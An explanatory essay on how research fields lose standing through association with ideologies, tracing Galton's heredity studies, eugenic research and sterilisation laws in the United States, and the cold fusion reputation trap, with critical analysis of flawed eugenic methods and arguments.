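# Eugenics, behavioural genetics and AI safety: can association with an ideology end a research field's standing?

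## What it means for a research field to lose its standing

Behavioural genetics is the study of how genetic and environmental differences contribute to differences in behaviour. In the usual account, the English scientist Francis Galton founded it in the late nineteenth century, its association with eugenics discredited it before and during the Second World War, and researchers revived it in the later twentieth century with twin studies and then with DNA. Historians dispute that account, and some have traced eugenic research well past 1945. This history is now relevant to AI safety research, a much younger field, because critics tie it to eugenics too, and to other groups that many people dislike. It is hard to judge whether such ties can end a field's standing without first settling what standing consists of and how a field loses it.

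### The basic terms

Eugenics, which Galton named in 1883, is the programme of improving human populations by influencing who has children. Some eugenicists wanted more births among people they thought superior, while "negative" eugenics meant preventing births among people they thought inferior. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports in *Genetics and human behaviour* (2002) that authorities in the United States, Europe and elsewhere segregated and sterilised hundreds of thousands of people, in addition to the victims of Nazi Germany's "euthanasia" programmes. Historians dispute how widely the word applies after 1945, since some scientists kept the aim of improvement but rejected the old rankings of race and class.

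Behavioural genetics became an organised field under that name only from about 1960, so the name applies to Galton's work only retrospectively. Its researchers compare relatives, breed laboratory animals and search DNA for variants associated with a trait. They study the effects of both genes and environment.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. The simplest calculation doubles the difference between the correlations for the two kinds of twins. If identical twins correlate at 0.8 on a trait and fraternal twins at 0.5, the estimate is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. This assumes that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings.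 The estimate describes differences among the people in the sample, not how much of any one person's trait comes from genes. It can also change with the environment. If every child received the same schooling, schooling would no longer contribute to differences in exam results, and the heritability of those results would rise. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics lists the misreading of such estimates among the main worries about the field.

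AI safety research is technical and policy research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm that could follow if people lost control of them. Researchers might test whether a model deceives its users, for example, or draft rules for what a company has to check before releasing a model.

### Three kinds of standing

A field has standing when other scientists give it credit, funders and universities support it, and the public trusts it. When a field loses credit with other scientists, papers in neighbouring subjects stop citing its work and its doctoral students struggle to find posts. The loss of institutional support is easier to document, because a university or funder has to decide to close an institute or end a grant programme. Polls can measure public trust, but pollsters seldom ask about small fields and may start only after a scandal.

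These signs all need careful interpretation, because citations also fall when researchers have solved a problem or a larger field has absorbed a smaller one, and a funder may cut a programme just to save money. The three kinds of standing also do not rise and fall together. *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (Ramsden, 2006) describes one example, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose. In 1961 he held a secure chair at University College London, but he objected to its title, Galton Professor of Eugenics, because he thought the "stigma of eugenics" was handicapping human genetics. The university supported him, and his worry was about how the name looked to everyone else.

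### Four links between a field and an ideology

Critics who tie a field to an ideology may have different links in mind. One is a shared founder. Galton studied heredity and also launched eugenics, but that has no bearing on whether a recent twin study is sound. Another is shared funding. Effective altruism, a movement that began around 2009 and tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, was an early source of money and people for AI safety research. Funders can influence which questions researchers ask, so a critic who looks at a field's funding may learn something about the work itself.

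Sometimes the findings seem to support the ideology. For example, high heritability for school results may seem to justify giving up on teaching some children, but only if one also assumes that heritable traits cannot change, which is false, and that the state should spend less on children who learn slowly, which is a political opinion. Finally, followers of an ideology may use a field's findings whether or not the findings support them or the researchers consent. Researchers can object in public, but they cannot stop anyone from quoting their work.

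A field is discredited by association when it loses standing because of such links, or because of its aims, although its findings have not failed. N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that a French physicist announced in 1903, were discredited by failed evidence instead, because other laboratories could not detect them. Many real cases are mixed. A scientist who detests an ideology will look harder for mistakes in the findings its supporters favour, and may well find some. One rough test is whether the critics would have accepted the same results from people they had no quarrel with. Another is whether the field regains credit when its evidence improves.

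### Stigma, boundary-work and the reputation trap

In 1963 the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word stigma for a mark that spoils a person's identity and spreads to those close to them. He took the word from the Greeks, who cut or burnt signs into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors so that others would avoid them. Ramsden applies the idea to sciences. Eugenicists had marked whole classes of people as unfit, and by the late 1930s the stigma was attaching to the eugenicists themselves and to the sciences closest to them. Goffman was most interested in how people live with a stigma, largely by controlling what others learn about them. Penrose did something similar when he renamed his laboratory's journal from *Annals of Eugenics* to *Annals of Human Genetics*.

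Another sociologist, Thomas Gieryn, used the term boundary-work for the ways scientists separate science from what they reject as non-science. They may expel people they call pseudoscientists, claim sole authority over a subject, extend their authority into new areas or keep outsiders such as journalists at bay. According to Ramsden, American demographers did some of this in the 1940s when they defined their discipline as a social science and blamed the excesses of eugenics on the biologists who had earlier worked with them. In 1965 the planners of a joint training programme found demographers and geneticists "abysmally ignorant of each other's fields". The planners had reason to exaggerate because they were promoting the programme, but their complaint suggests that the boundary had left each field knowing too little about the other.

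Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, describes a more extreme condition, the reputation trap. A subject is in the trap when it is so disreputable that anyone who examines it with an open mind loses reputation too. The stigma then harms people already in the field and also keeps away the outsiders whose judgement could show whether the field deserves its reputation.

### Cold fusion

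Price's example is cold fusion, where the trap is easier to see because no ideology was involved. On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a table top. They had run an electric current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode that absorbed deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, and had measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat the experiment, and most failed. On 1 May researchers from the California Institute of Technology attacked the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society, and many physicists regarded the matter as closed. In November a US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source and advised against special funding. But it also wrote that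 it could not say that all the claims had been proved or disproved, and it favoured modest support for careful experiments.

How much the failures proved is still in dispute. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), who admit to being partial, argue in their history *Gatekeeping* that most of the attempts were not replications. Fleischmann and Pons had published few details of how they prepared the palladium, so other groups improvised. The two men said that only 10 to 20 per cent of their electrodes gave excess heat, and a well-known failed attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a single electrode. At that rate, a test of one electrode would find nothing at least four times in five even if the effect were real. These objections do not explain every negative result, however. One group used Fleischmann and Pons's own equipment and reported in *Nature* in 1990 that it had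 seen no sign of fusion.

The evidence for cold fusion failed first, and then doubts about the claim turned into doubts about anyone who took an interest in it. David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, wondered in print in 1990 whether "unrestrained mockery" might have ended cold fusion sooner. In December 1993 the Italian physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi told the physics faculty of the University of Rome about new experiments that he believed answered the main criticisms. His friend David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist, recalled that the professors listened politely, took none of it in, and were sad that so fine a scientist had not given up his obsession.

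The stigma of cold fusion also affected people who had not previously worked on it. In 2009 the American television programme *60 Minutes* sent Robert Duncan, an expert in measuring energy at the University of Missouri, to inspect a laboratory in Israel. He had assumed that cold fusion had been debunked long ago, but he came back thinking the excess heat was real. Messinger and colleagues report that after the broadcast a prominent professor telephoned him in a rage, refused to go through the data with him and spoke of "you charlatans".

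Price argues that scientists dismiss cold fusion by circular reasoning. They ignore new positive results because they consider it pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because attempts to repeat it failed in 1989. Exclusion from mainstream science also lowered the quality of the work. Goodstein noticed that cold fusion papers almost never appeared in refereed journals and so escaped normal criticism, while researchers inside the field felt under siege and were reluctant to criticise one another. Crackpots flourished, so a sceptic who looked into the field would have found plenty to confirm its bad reputation.

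Funders began to support cold fusion research again while the original claim remained unproved, more because of Google's involvement than because of any result. From 2015 Google paid for about a dozen projects involving some 30 researchers, who reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. The European Union nevertheless gave two research teams about €9.7 million in total, and cited Google's interest in its description of one project. ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research, then put about $10 million into eight projects.

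### When is a shunned idea worth a look?

Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, also worries that a warning of catastrophe could end up in the same trap. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that how much error people should tolerate depends on the harm each kind of error does. Emergency rooms admit many patients with harmless chest pain to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. So the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price (2023) applies this rule to the risks of AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

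An idea is worth investigating whenever its probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of a proper investigation and *L* is the loss from ignoring the idea if it is right. For an idea with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, a $10 million investigation is worth making if it might prevent a loss of more than $10 billion.

Most shunned ideas deserve to be shunned, though, and Price himself grants that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded. His critics accepted the rule but denied that cold fusion met it. He thought a 5 per cent chance of being real should earn the subject serious attention, but they put the chance much lower. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, argued that the process ought to produce gamma rays, which nobody had detected. The arithmetic is also weak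 because the estimate of *L* often comes from the people making the claim, who can make almost any idea qualify by describing a large enough catastrophe. Reputation is a crude guide, but it helps scientists with limited time decide whom to hear first.

Andrea Rossi, the inventor who first drew Price to the subject, did not help Price's case. In 2011 Rossi, an Italian engineer, announced the E-Cat, a reactor that he said produced commercially useful heat from nickel and hydrogen. In 2015 Price thought fraud or a large, persistent error increasingly unlikely, partly because teams of Swedish and Italian physicists had written two favourable test reports. He later bet, at long odds, that within three years either Rossi or a rival inventor, Robert Godes, would have fairly convincing evidence of a working device. Rossi then sued his American licensee, Industrial Heat, for $89 million. Industrial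 Heat (2016) replied that it had tried for over three years to substantiate his results, "all without success". The suit ended during the trial with no payment to Rossi, according to the defendants' law firm, Jones Day, in *Investors resolve dispute with claimed inventor of low energy nuclear reaction device* (2017). In 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not delivered and wrote of "evidence of dishonesty" in his dealings with the company, though he still thought Godes's device probably worked. Dunning (2026), in *Testing the Rossi E-Cat*, an episode of a sceptics' podcast, reports that Rossi has never allowed an independent test of a unit and turned down a million dollars to run one demonstration with a meter on the grounding wire.

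None of this refutes the rule, which calls for investigation rather than belief. Rossi's licensee, Industrial Heat, investigated for three years and was not convinced. But Price had also written that a false positive costs very little, which may not have been true for Industrial Heat. Price's estimates also stayed high after Rossi. In 2022 he gave at least an 80 per cent chance that Clean Planet, a Japanese company, had the heat-producing devices it claimed. The Japanese business press then expected an industrial boiler based on them to be on sale by 2023. In January 2026 Messinger and colleagues, including Price, were still waiting for Clean Planet or anyone else to release a working prototype.

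## Galton's study of heredity and the purpose behind it, 1865–1911

Francis Galton was a wealthy traveller and geographer, and a half-cousin of Charles Darwin. He turned to heredity after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Its first chapter, on how breeders change domestic animals, fascinated him, and from his first publication on heredity he asked whether people could be bred for talent in the same way. He had no intelligence tests and nobody yet knew about genes, so over the next 25 years he counted famous relatives, sent questionnaires to twins and collected family heights. The results vary widely in quality.

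### The articles of 1865

In *Hereditary Talent and Character* (1865), published as two magazine articles, Galton went through a biographical list of 605 notable people who lived between 1453 and 1853. He found 102 family relationships among them, about one for every six names. When he checked the names beginning with M in a much larger and less selective biographical dictionary, the proportion fell to one in eleven. He inferred that parents pass on mental qualities much as they pass on physical ones.

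Galton recognised the objection that an eminent man's son has a better start in life. To meet it, he kept only the 330 people on his list who had distinguished themselves in science and literature, where he thought nobody enjoyed any favour "beyond the advantage of a good education". Fifty-one of them still had distinguished relatives. But a good education was itself a considerable advantage in England before state schooling. Galton also compared these families with European students in general, rather than with families of similar wealth and connections. He did once name the right comparison, when he said he believed that a Lord Chancellor's son who went into the law was over a thousand times more likely to become Chancellor than the son of equally rich but undistinguished parents. However, he had no figures for the second group.

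In the same articles, Galton imagined a breeding programme in which the state examined its young men and women, matched the ten best of each, gave every couple £5,000 and paid for their children's upbringing. The sovereign would give away the brides in Westminster Abbey. He offered this as a fantasy, but the second article has a more serious version. In it, a nation divided its young people into two castes, A for those with the best natural gifts and B for "the refuse", and each caste married only within itself. If couples in A raised slightly more than two and a half children and couples in B slightly fewer than one and a half, B would shrink from half the population to a third in one generation. Averages of 2⅔ and 1⅓ children, which fit his result, would reduce B to a fifth after two generations. He thought custom could bring this about if people hurried marriages in A, delayed them in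 B and disapproved of marriages between the two. He concluded that "the improvement of the breed of mankind" was "no insuperable difficulty".

Galton's view of heredity made selective breeding look more useful than education. He doubted that children inherit habits their parents acquired, and he was largely right. On that view, teachers have to start again with every generation, while the effects of selective breeding would last.

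Galton also ranked whole peoples. He described American Indians as cold and taciturn and West Africans as impulsive and undignified, and he took both temperaments to be inborn. His evidence was the impressions of observers, most of whom he did not name.

### *Hereditary Genius*

Galton stated his purpose on the first page of *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He wrote that "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce a highly gifted race, and that humanity had a duty to find out how far this power went and to use it.

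The book applied the method of 1865 on a larger scale. Galton called a man eminent if only about one man in 4,000 reached his rank, and he judged ability by reputation. His first group was the 286 judges who sat in England between 1660 and 1865, of whom 109 had at least one eminent relative. More distant relatives were less often eminent. Galton estimated that 12.6 per cent of the judges' sons were eminent, compared with 2.6 per cent of their grandfathers and 0.5 per cent of their first cousins. If one man in 4,000 was eminent in the general population, a judge's son was about 500 times as likely as the average man to be eminent.

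These percentages are unreliable. Galton gave up trying to count all the relatives and assumed, for instance, that each judge had one son. If judges averaged two, the figure for sons would halve. He also subtracted 24 from 286 and got 242, which made all the percentages slightly too high.

The pattern itself is more convincing, because it recurred when Galton added statesmen, commanders, writers, scientists, poets, artists and clergymen, a total of 300 families and nearly 1,000 eminent men. But inherited privilege would produce the same pattern as inherited ability. A judge shares more of his heredity with his son than with his cousin, and he will also do more for his son's career. Galton reported that 24 of the 30 Lord Chancellors (80 per cent) had eminent relatives, compared with about 36 per cent of the other judges, and took this as evidence that abler men come from abler families. Chancellors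 also had more jobs to give their relatives, an objection that Galton mentioned and answered by listing relatives he considered impressive.

Galton's best attempt to separate heredity from social advantage used the nephews of popes. Popes could not marry, and many gave their nephews the kind of help that other eminent men gave their sons. If social help made men eminent, the nephews should have done about as well as those sons, but Galton said that they had not. The design was clever because the nephews had received the privilege with less of the heredity. However, Galton gave no count, and he admitted that he had not studied the Italian families with any special care. An uncle's patronage is also a poor substitute for growing up in the household of a successful lawyer or writer.

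Galton's chapter on the oarsmen of the Tyne has the same difficulty. His main example of hereditary gifts was the Clasper family. Henry Clasper won the championship of the river for eight years, often with a crew made up entirely of his relatives, and three of his brothers ranked as first-rate or able oarsmen. But Henry also built racing boats, his father worked on the river as a keelman, and the brothers had trained together for years.

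### Twins

By 1875 Galton accepted that family statistics would not settle the matter. Critics kept telling him that small accidents of upbringing decided a man's career and that no table could include them. In *The History of Twins* (1875), he tried to get round this problem by studying how alike twins stayed over their lives. He sent printed questions to twins and their relatives, and asked each for the addresses of other twins. He wanted to know whether twins who were very alike as children became less alike once they led separate lives, and whether twins who were unlike from the start grew more similar in the same home and school.

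Galton received about 80 reports of twins who were closely alike, 35 of them detailed. Some of these 35 pairs had stayed alike into old age. The families of the others attributed their differences almost entirely to illness, such as scarlet fever. He also had 20 detailed reports of twins who were sharply different from the start, and none of their families said that a shared upbringing had made them more alike. Galton concluded that "nature prevails enormously over nurture" among people of the same country and social rank. He worried that readers would not believe him because the evidence seemed "to prove too much".

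The Spectator reasonably objected on 6 November 1875 that 35 cases was "obviously a very small number" for an important theory. The historical study *Francis Galton on twins, heredity and social class*, which draws on his surviving working papers, shows that the inquiry was larger than critics could have known, with several hundred questionnaires. More questionnaires would not have fixed its other faults. Galton measured nothing himself and relied on what families remembered, and families with striking stories were probably keener to reply. When twins grew apart and nobody could name an outside cause, he assumed that a hidden inborn difference had emerged late and attributed the change to nature, so unexplained differences could only support his view.

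Galton's twin study differed from the modern kind, which compares identical with fraternal pairs. He knew that some twins develop from one egg and others from two, and he noticed that same-sex twins tended to be either very alike or very unlike. But he did not sort his pairs by type and compare them, and biologists had not yet established the modern concept of identical twins.

Galton then drew a broader conclusion than his own limits allowed. He ended the twins paper by defending his earlier method of comparing people's success in life, arguing that researchers could ignore small differences in nurture because they hardly matter. But each pair of twins had grown up in the same home, so their histories could not show how much it mattered to be born to a judge rather than a labourer, which was the main doubt about *Hereditary Genius*.

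### A name for the programme

Galton named eugenics in a footnote to *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development* (1883), taking the name from a Greek word meaning "good in stock". He defined it as the science of improving stock, including anything that gave "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing over the less suitable. He said in the book that he wanted to learn whether history showed that "supplanting insufficient human stock by better strains" was practicable. Popular Science Monthly's *Francis Galton* quotes this passage beside the statement of duty from 1869.

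Most of the book is less alarming than that. Galton reported on whistles for testing who could hear high notes, blended photographs of faces, and people who see numbers arranged in shapes or colours, and he reprinted the material on twins. Near the end he suggested giving candidates for posts extra marks if they came from healthy, long-lived and successful families, and he expected that endowments might one day help gifted people to marry. These ideas were milder than the two castes of 1865, and they relied on rewards. But he also thought it kinder to replace "poor races" with better ones than to improve them by harsh selection from within.

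### Regression to the mean

Galton's most lasting discovery began with his work on seeds. In 1877 he reported that large seeds produced offspring smaller than themselves and small seeds produced larger ones, so that both moved towards the average. He offered prizes for family records to find out whether the same held for people.

Galton, in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), used the heights of 930 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale, and averaged the two parents to get what he called the mid-parent. The population average was 68¼ inches. For each inch that the mid-parent stood above or below that average, the children stood on average two thirds of an inch above or below it. This ratio is the slope of the line relating the two heights, and the rule can be written as follows:

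expected height of child = 68.25 + ⅔ × (mid-parent height − 68.25)

If the parents average 3 inches above the mean, at 71¼ inches, their children should average 2 inches above it, at 70¼. The children of parents 3 inches below the mean should average only 2 inches below. Galton found that about half of children fell within an inch and a half of the average for parents like theirs. In *Natural Inheritance* (1889), his book-length account, he named this two-thirds ratio "Filial Regression" and halved it to one third for cases where only one parent's height is known.

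The spread of heights can stay the same from one generation to the next despite regression. Ordinary couples far outnumber very tall ones, and some of their children turn out very tall, which replaces the tall people lost by regression. Regression also appears when sons are compared with their parents. Galton found that men 3 inches above average had mid-parents only about 1 inch above it. Sons cannot affect their parents' heights, so regression is not a force acting on families. It occurs because, when two measurements are imperfectly related, cases chosen for being extreme on the first tend to be closer to average on the second.

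Galton thought that the children of very tall parents were usually closer to average height because they inherited partly from distant ancestors, who were on average mediocre and diluted the parents' contribution. The effect does not require such dilution. Very tall people usually owe some of their height to luck in their upbringing, or to combinations of genes that they do not pass on whole. Measurement errors add to the effect, and Galton often could not tell whether people had been measured with their shoes on.

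The slope also does not explain why children resemble their parents, because families share food and habits as well as heredity. Galton chose height partly because he thought upbringing had little influence on it, an assumption he could not make about success at the Bar.

### What outlived the purpose

Galton wrote that he had cared for seeds only "as means of throwing light on heredity in man", and since 1865 he had wanted that knowledge for the sake of breeding. But the formula does not depend on his motive. In 1888 he generalised the idea to correlation, a measure of how closely any two quantities vary together. The slopes in his height data, two thirds in one direction and one third in the other, correspond to a correlation of about 0.47. Researchers in every science that uses statistics took up both methods. Medical researchers, for example, need regression to the mean to explain why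 patients who enter a trial at their worst tend to improve even on a placebo.

The methods could also produce results that contradicted Galton's views. Alice Lee, a mathematician who worked with his follower Karl Pearson, looked for a relationship between skull capacity and intellectual ability and found none. Galton was disappointed and told her that he disagreed. Regression also led him to doubt his own scheme. In a new preface to *Hereditary Genius* in 1892, he argued that selecting among ordinary variations could not permanently improve a race, because the offspring would keep regressing toward the old average, and that only sudden new types, which he called sports, could do it. He was mistaken, since the descendants of selected parents can settle around a new average. His conclusion still undercut the two castes of 1865, but he remained a eugenicist.

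His studies of eminence are harder to separate from his aims. They support the case for breeding only if Victorian reputations measured inborn ability and privilege explained little, and Galton accepted both assumptions on thin evidence. He had even less evidence for his racial rankings. In the same preface, he still hoped for a race as far above modern Europeans as he supposed Europeans to be above "the lowest of the Negro races".

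### The laboratory and the chair

Galton began to campaign for eugenics in earnest only when he was nearly eighty, with a public lecture in 1901. He wrote in 1908 that the public had not been ready in 1865, and that he had thought too much about regulating marriage and too little about self-interest and religious feeling.

He also paid for research. In 1904 he founded the Eugenics Record Office at University College London, with a small staff to collect family histories. Pearson, the college's professor of applied mathematics, took it over in 1906. It reopened the next year as the Galton Eugenics Laboratory. In the preface to a 1907 edition of *Inquiries into Human Faculty*, Galton noted with satisfaction that the University of London now recognised the movement his book had started.

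Galton died in January 1911 and left the university money for a permanent chair of eugenics. Pearson was the first to hold it, until 1933. He combined the Galton Laboratory with his own Biometric Laboratory, where he and his assistants developed the statistics Galton had begun. From 1913 the combined body was called the Department of Applied Statistics and Eugenics. The chair kept eugenics in its title until the 1960s.

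## Eugenic research institutes and their scientific critics, 1910–1939

While Karl Pearson was building up his department in London, the American zoologist Charles Davenport opened a second centre for eugenic research at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island. Davenport had learned statistics from Galton and Pearson during a sabbatical in 1899–1900, but he then embraced the laws of inheritance that Gregor Mendel had found in peas and that biologists rediscovered in 1900. Pearson distrusted Mendelian explanations of human traits, while Davenport applied them to almost everything. By the 1930s many geneticists had turned against Davenport's school, and in 1939 its sponsor closed the eugenics office at Cold Spring Harbor. The question is whether the school lost its standing because its findings were weak or because its politics offended many scientists.

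### How the Eugenics Record Office worked

Davenport already ran a station for experimental evolution at Cold Spring Harbor, funded by the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research body endowed by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. In 1910 he persuaded Mary Harriman, a railway owner's widow, to pay for a Eugenics Record Office next door. According to Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Record Office (ERO)*, she began with $10,000, and Davenport hired Harry Laughlin, who shared his interest in breeding chickens, to run the office. In 1918 Harriman gave it to the Carnegie Institution with an endowment of $500,000, according to DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, papers drawn up when the office closed. Laughlin stayed in charge throughout.

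The Eugenics Record Office collected family histories through interviews and by post. It trained field workers in summer courses and sent them to interview families and their neighbours. When someone sent in a family history, Laughlin wrote to that person's relatives and offered them two copies of a blank "Record of Family Traits", one to keep and one to return, as his form letter requesting pedigree information shows. Clerks indexed the results by trait. The American Philosophical Society's *Eugenics Record Office Records* still fill 330.5 feet of shelves.

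Much of this material was gossip. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) describes how Anna Wendt Finlayson, a field worker, studied the Dack family of western Pennsylvania. William Dack had been dead for almost fifty years, but old settlers remembered him as "a peculiar, silly old fellow" who drank and stole sheep. Finlayson did meet James Dack, and decided from his conversation that he had a "child-like mind". The office drew pedigree charts from judgements like these, then looked for a Mendelian pattern in the charts.

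### One gene for "feeblemindedness"

"Feeblemindedness" was a loose label for low intelligence that officials often stretched to cover people they thought immoral or unable to support themselves. Davenport and the psychologist Henry Goddard believed that a single recessive gene caused it. Such a gene has a visible effect only in people who inherit two copies, one from each parent. People with one copy, called carriers, seem normal but can pass the gene on. Each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies.

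This theory was difficult to test with the office's records. When two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, the researchers assumed that both were carriers and searched the family for earlier cases. If somebody remembered an ancestor as odd, that could serve as the missing evidence. Davenport found Mendelian patterns elsewhere just as easily. In 1916 he published pedigrees that he believed showed the inheritance of pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin in the diet, and in 1919 he attributed the love of the sea in naval families to a sex-linked recessive gene.

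The earliest thorough attack came from other eugenicists. In 1913 David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London accused the Americans of "extraordinary carelessness". He found case descriptions that did not match the tables, carriers described as normal in one place and intermediate in another, and ratios that did not fit the theory they supposedly confirmed. He also objected to Davenport's advice that "weakness should marry strength". On Davenport's own theory, the children of such a marriage would all be carriers who looked normal, so the advice would hide the defect for generations, as Cain explains in *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*.

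Heron may have been harsher because his laboratory disliked Mendelism. But he and Pearson wanted eugenics to succeed, and Heron feared that bad work would place it outside "the pale of true science". They did not object to the Americans' aims but still rejected their results. This is good evidence that the office's research failed on its merits, well before eugenics became an embarrassment.

### From the records to the law

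Laughlin cared more about legislation than about research. He drafted a model law for the compulsory sterilisation of people the state judged unfit, and Virginia based much of its law on it. According to Ludmerer's *Genetics and American Society* (1972), thirty states had passed sterilisation laws by 1931.

Virginia tested its law on Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. Laughlin's expert opinion for the case called the chance that her feeblemindedness was not hereditary "exceptionally remote". American Heritage reports that Buck's mother had given her up when she was four, and she became pregnant when a friend of her foster parents raped her. Her foster parents then had her committed to the institution, where she would have the baby out of sight. Laughlin almost certainly did not know about the rape. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to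 one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, counting Buck, her mother and her baby, wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

American states had sterilised roughly 36,000 people under eugenic laws by the early 1940s. California carried out nearly half of the coercive sterilisations before the Second World War, according to the History News Network.

Laughlin also gave evidence to Congress on immigration. In 1921 he asked prison superintendents to list their inmates by nationality, and he divided each nationality's share of prisoners by its share of the general population. A result of 1 meant that the two shares were equal. Northern Europeans scored 1 or less, while southern and eastern Europeans scored well above 1, and Laughlin attributed the difference to heredity.

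Joseph Gilman, who taught at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, criticised Laughlin's calculation in 1924. Laughlin had counted prisoners in 1921 but used population figures from the 1910 census. If a group had grown from 2 to 4 per cent of the population in those years, and made up 4 per cent of prisoners in 1921, its true score would be 1, but Laughlin's method would give it 2. Laughlin defended the older census by arguing that immigrants took time to get arrested, but he had no such defence for ignoring age and sex. Most prisoners were young men, and so were many recent immigrants, because men often came first to find work. Prisons in the north-east, where immigrants were concentrated, had also answered his questionnaire more often than prisons elsewhere.

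The Immigration Act of 1924 based its quotas on the 1890 census, taken before most southern and eastern European immigrants had arrived. Herbert Jennings, a geneticist at Johns Hopkins University, used Laughlin's own figures to show that this would bring almost no eugenic benefit. A European-born population with the 1890 mix of national origins would send practically as many people to institutions as one with the 1910 mix. Congress passed the Act anyway. Ludmerer considers the genetic argument essential to these laws but only one of several reasons for them.

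### The recessive-gene calculation

Even if the eugenicists had been right that one recessive gene caused every case of feeblemindedness, sterilising everyone affected would have reduced it very slowly, because most copies of a rare recessive gene are in unaffected carriers.

Let *q* be the gene's frequency, meaning its share of all the copies at that place in the population's DNA. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a share *q*² of them will have two copies and show the trait, and a share 2*q*(1 − *q*) will be carriers. Now suppose that nobody with the trait has children. The parents of the next generation come from the remaining 1 − *q*² of the population, and the carriers among them pass on the gene half the time. Its new frequency is therefore:

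*q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*²) = *q* / (1 + *q*)

Repeating the step shows that 1/*q* rises by exactly one in each generation. If the frequency starts at *q*₀, after *n* generations it will be:

*q*ₙ = *q*₀ / (1 + *n* *q*₀)

For a trait found in 1 person in 100, *q*₀ is 0.1, since 0.1² is 0.01. To bring the trait down to 1 in 1,000, *q* has to fall to about 0.0316, so 1/*q* has to rise from 10 to 31.6, which takes about 22 generations.

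| People with the trait | Gene frequency | Carriers in the population | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 18% | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0316 | 6.1% | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.0% | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.6% | 306 |

Progress slows because the policy reaches fewer and fewer of the gene's copies. When 1 person in 100 has the trait, there are 18 carriers for each affected person, but when 1 in 10,000 has it, there are 198.

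The English geneticist R. C. Punnett used this argument in 1917. He put the time needed at more than 8,000 years, according to Thomas Matthew Morgan's history thesis, *Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics* (2024). The formula gives a similar figure for a fall to 1 in 100,000, which takes 306 generations of 27 years, or about 8,300 years, though the frequency never reaches zero.

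The statistician and eugenicist R. A. Fisher replied in 1924 that Punnett should have looked at the start of the process. In the first generation, the gene's frequency would fall from 0.1 to 0.0909, and the trait's from 1 person in 100 to 1 in 121. Fisher thought this drop of about 17 per cent in the trait was well worth having.

Both men used the same mathematics, but it could not settle their disagreement about whether to judge the policy by its first generation or by its final goal. Fisher's figure also depended on the trait being common. For a trait that initially affected 1 person in 10,000, the first generation would bring a fall of only 2 per cent. The formula also assumes that affected people would have as many children as everyone else without the policy and none with it, but many of the people whom states sterilised were already in institutions, where they had little chance to become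 parents.

The actual sterilisation programme was much too small to produce Fisher's 17 per cent reduction. If 1 American in 100 had been feebleminded, there would have been about 1.3 million such people in 1940, and 36,000 operations would have reached fewer than 3 per cent of them. On the eugenicists' own assumptions, that would have reduced the trait by about half of one per cent in a generation. A determined eugenicist could have taken this as a reason to sterilise more people, or to search for carriers as well, because the calculation could not show how many forced operations a given reduction justified.

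The argument also started from the eugenicists' own theory, which was false. In the 1930s the British physician Lionel Penrose and others showed that mental disability had many causes, so the calculation applied at most to a few rare conditions. According to Ludmerer, the geneticist L. C. Dunn suggested that some biologists remained cautious eugenicists because they had never worked out the effects of selection. This may be true of them, but Fisher understood those effects as well as anyone and remained a eugenicist.

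### The critics inside genetics

*Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that early geneticists in Britain and elsewhere were divided over eugenics, with some supporting the movement, some opposing it and others keeping out of it. The most eminent American critic was Thomas Hunt Morgan, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on fruit fly genetics. In January 1915 he complained to Davenport about the "reckless statements" in the *Journal of Heredity*.

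Morgan set out his scientific objections in 1925. He wrote that it was extravagant to claim one gene for feeblemindedness when nobody had defined where it began and ended. He also argued that families who had lived for generations in demoralising conditions might pass on drink and crime by example. He thought social reform would probably deal with part of the problem faster than selective breeding would. He was also worried about appearances, and warned the English geneticist William Bateson that geneticists should not become "the tail to the eugenic kite".

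Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins, had been one of the movement's keenest supporters and wrote seventeen articles on human heredity between 1908 and 1913. But in 1927 he wrote in *The American Mercury* that eugenicists who preached that superior people have superior children were contradicting the best-established facts of genetics. William Castle of Harvard had been Davenport's student and was still his friend, yet in 1930 he publicly attacked Davenport's study of race crossing in Jamaica because its data did not support its conclusions.

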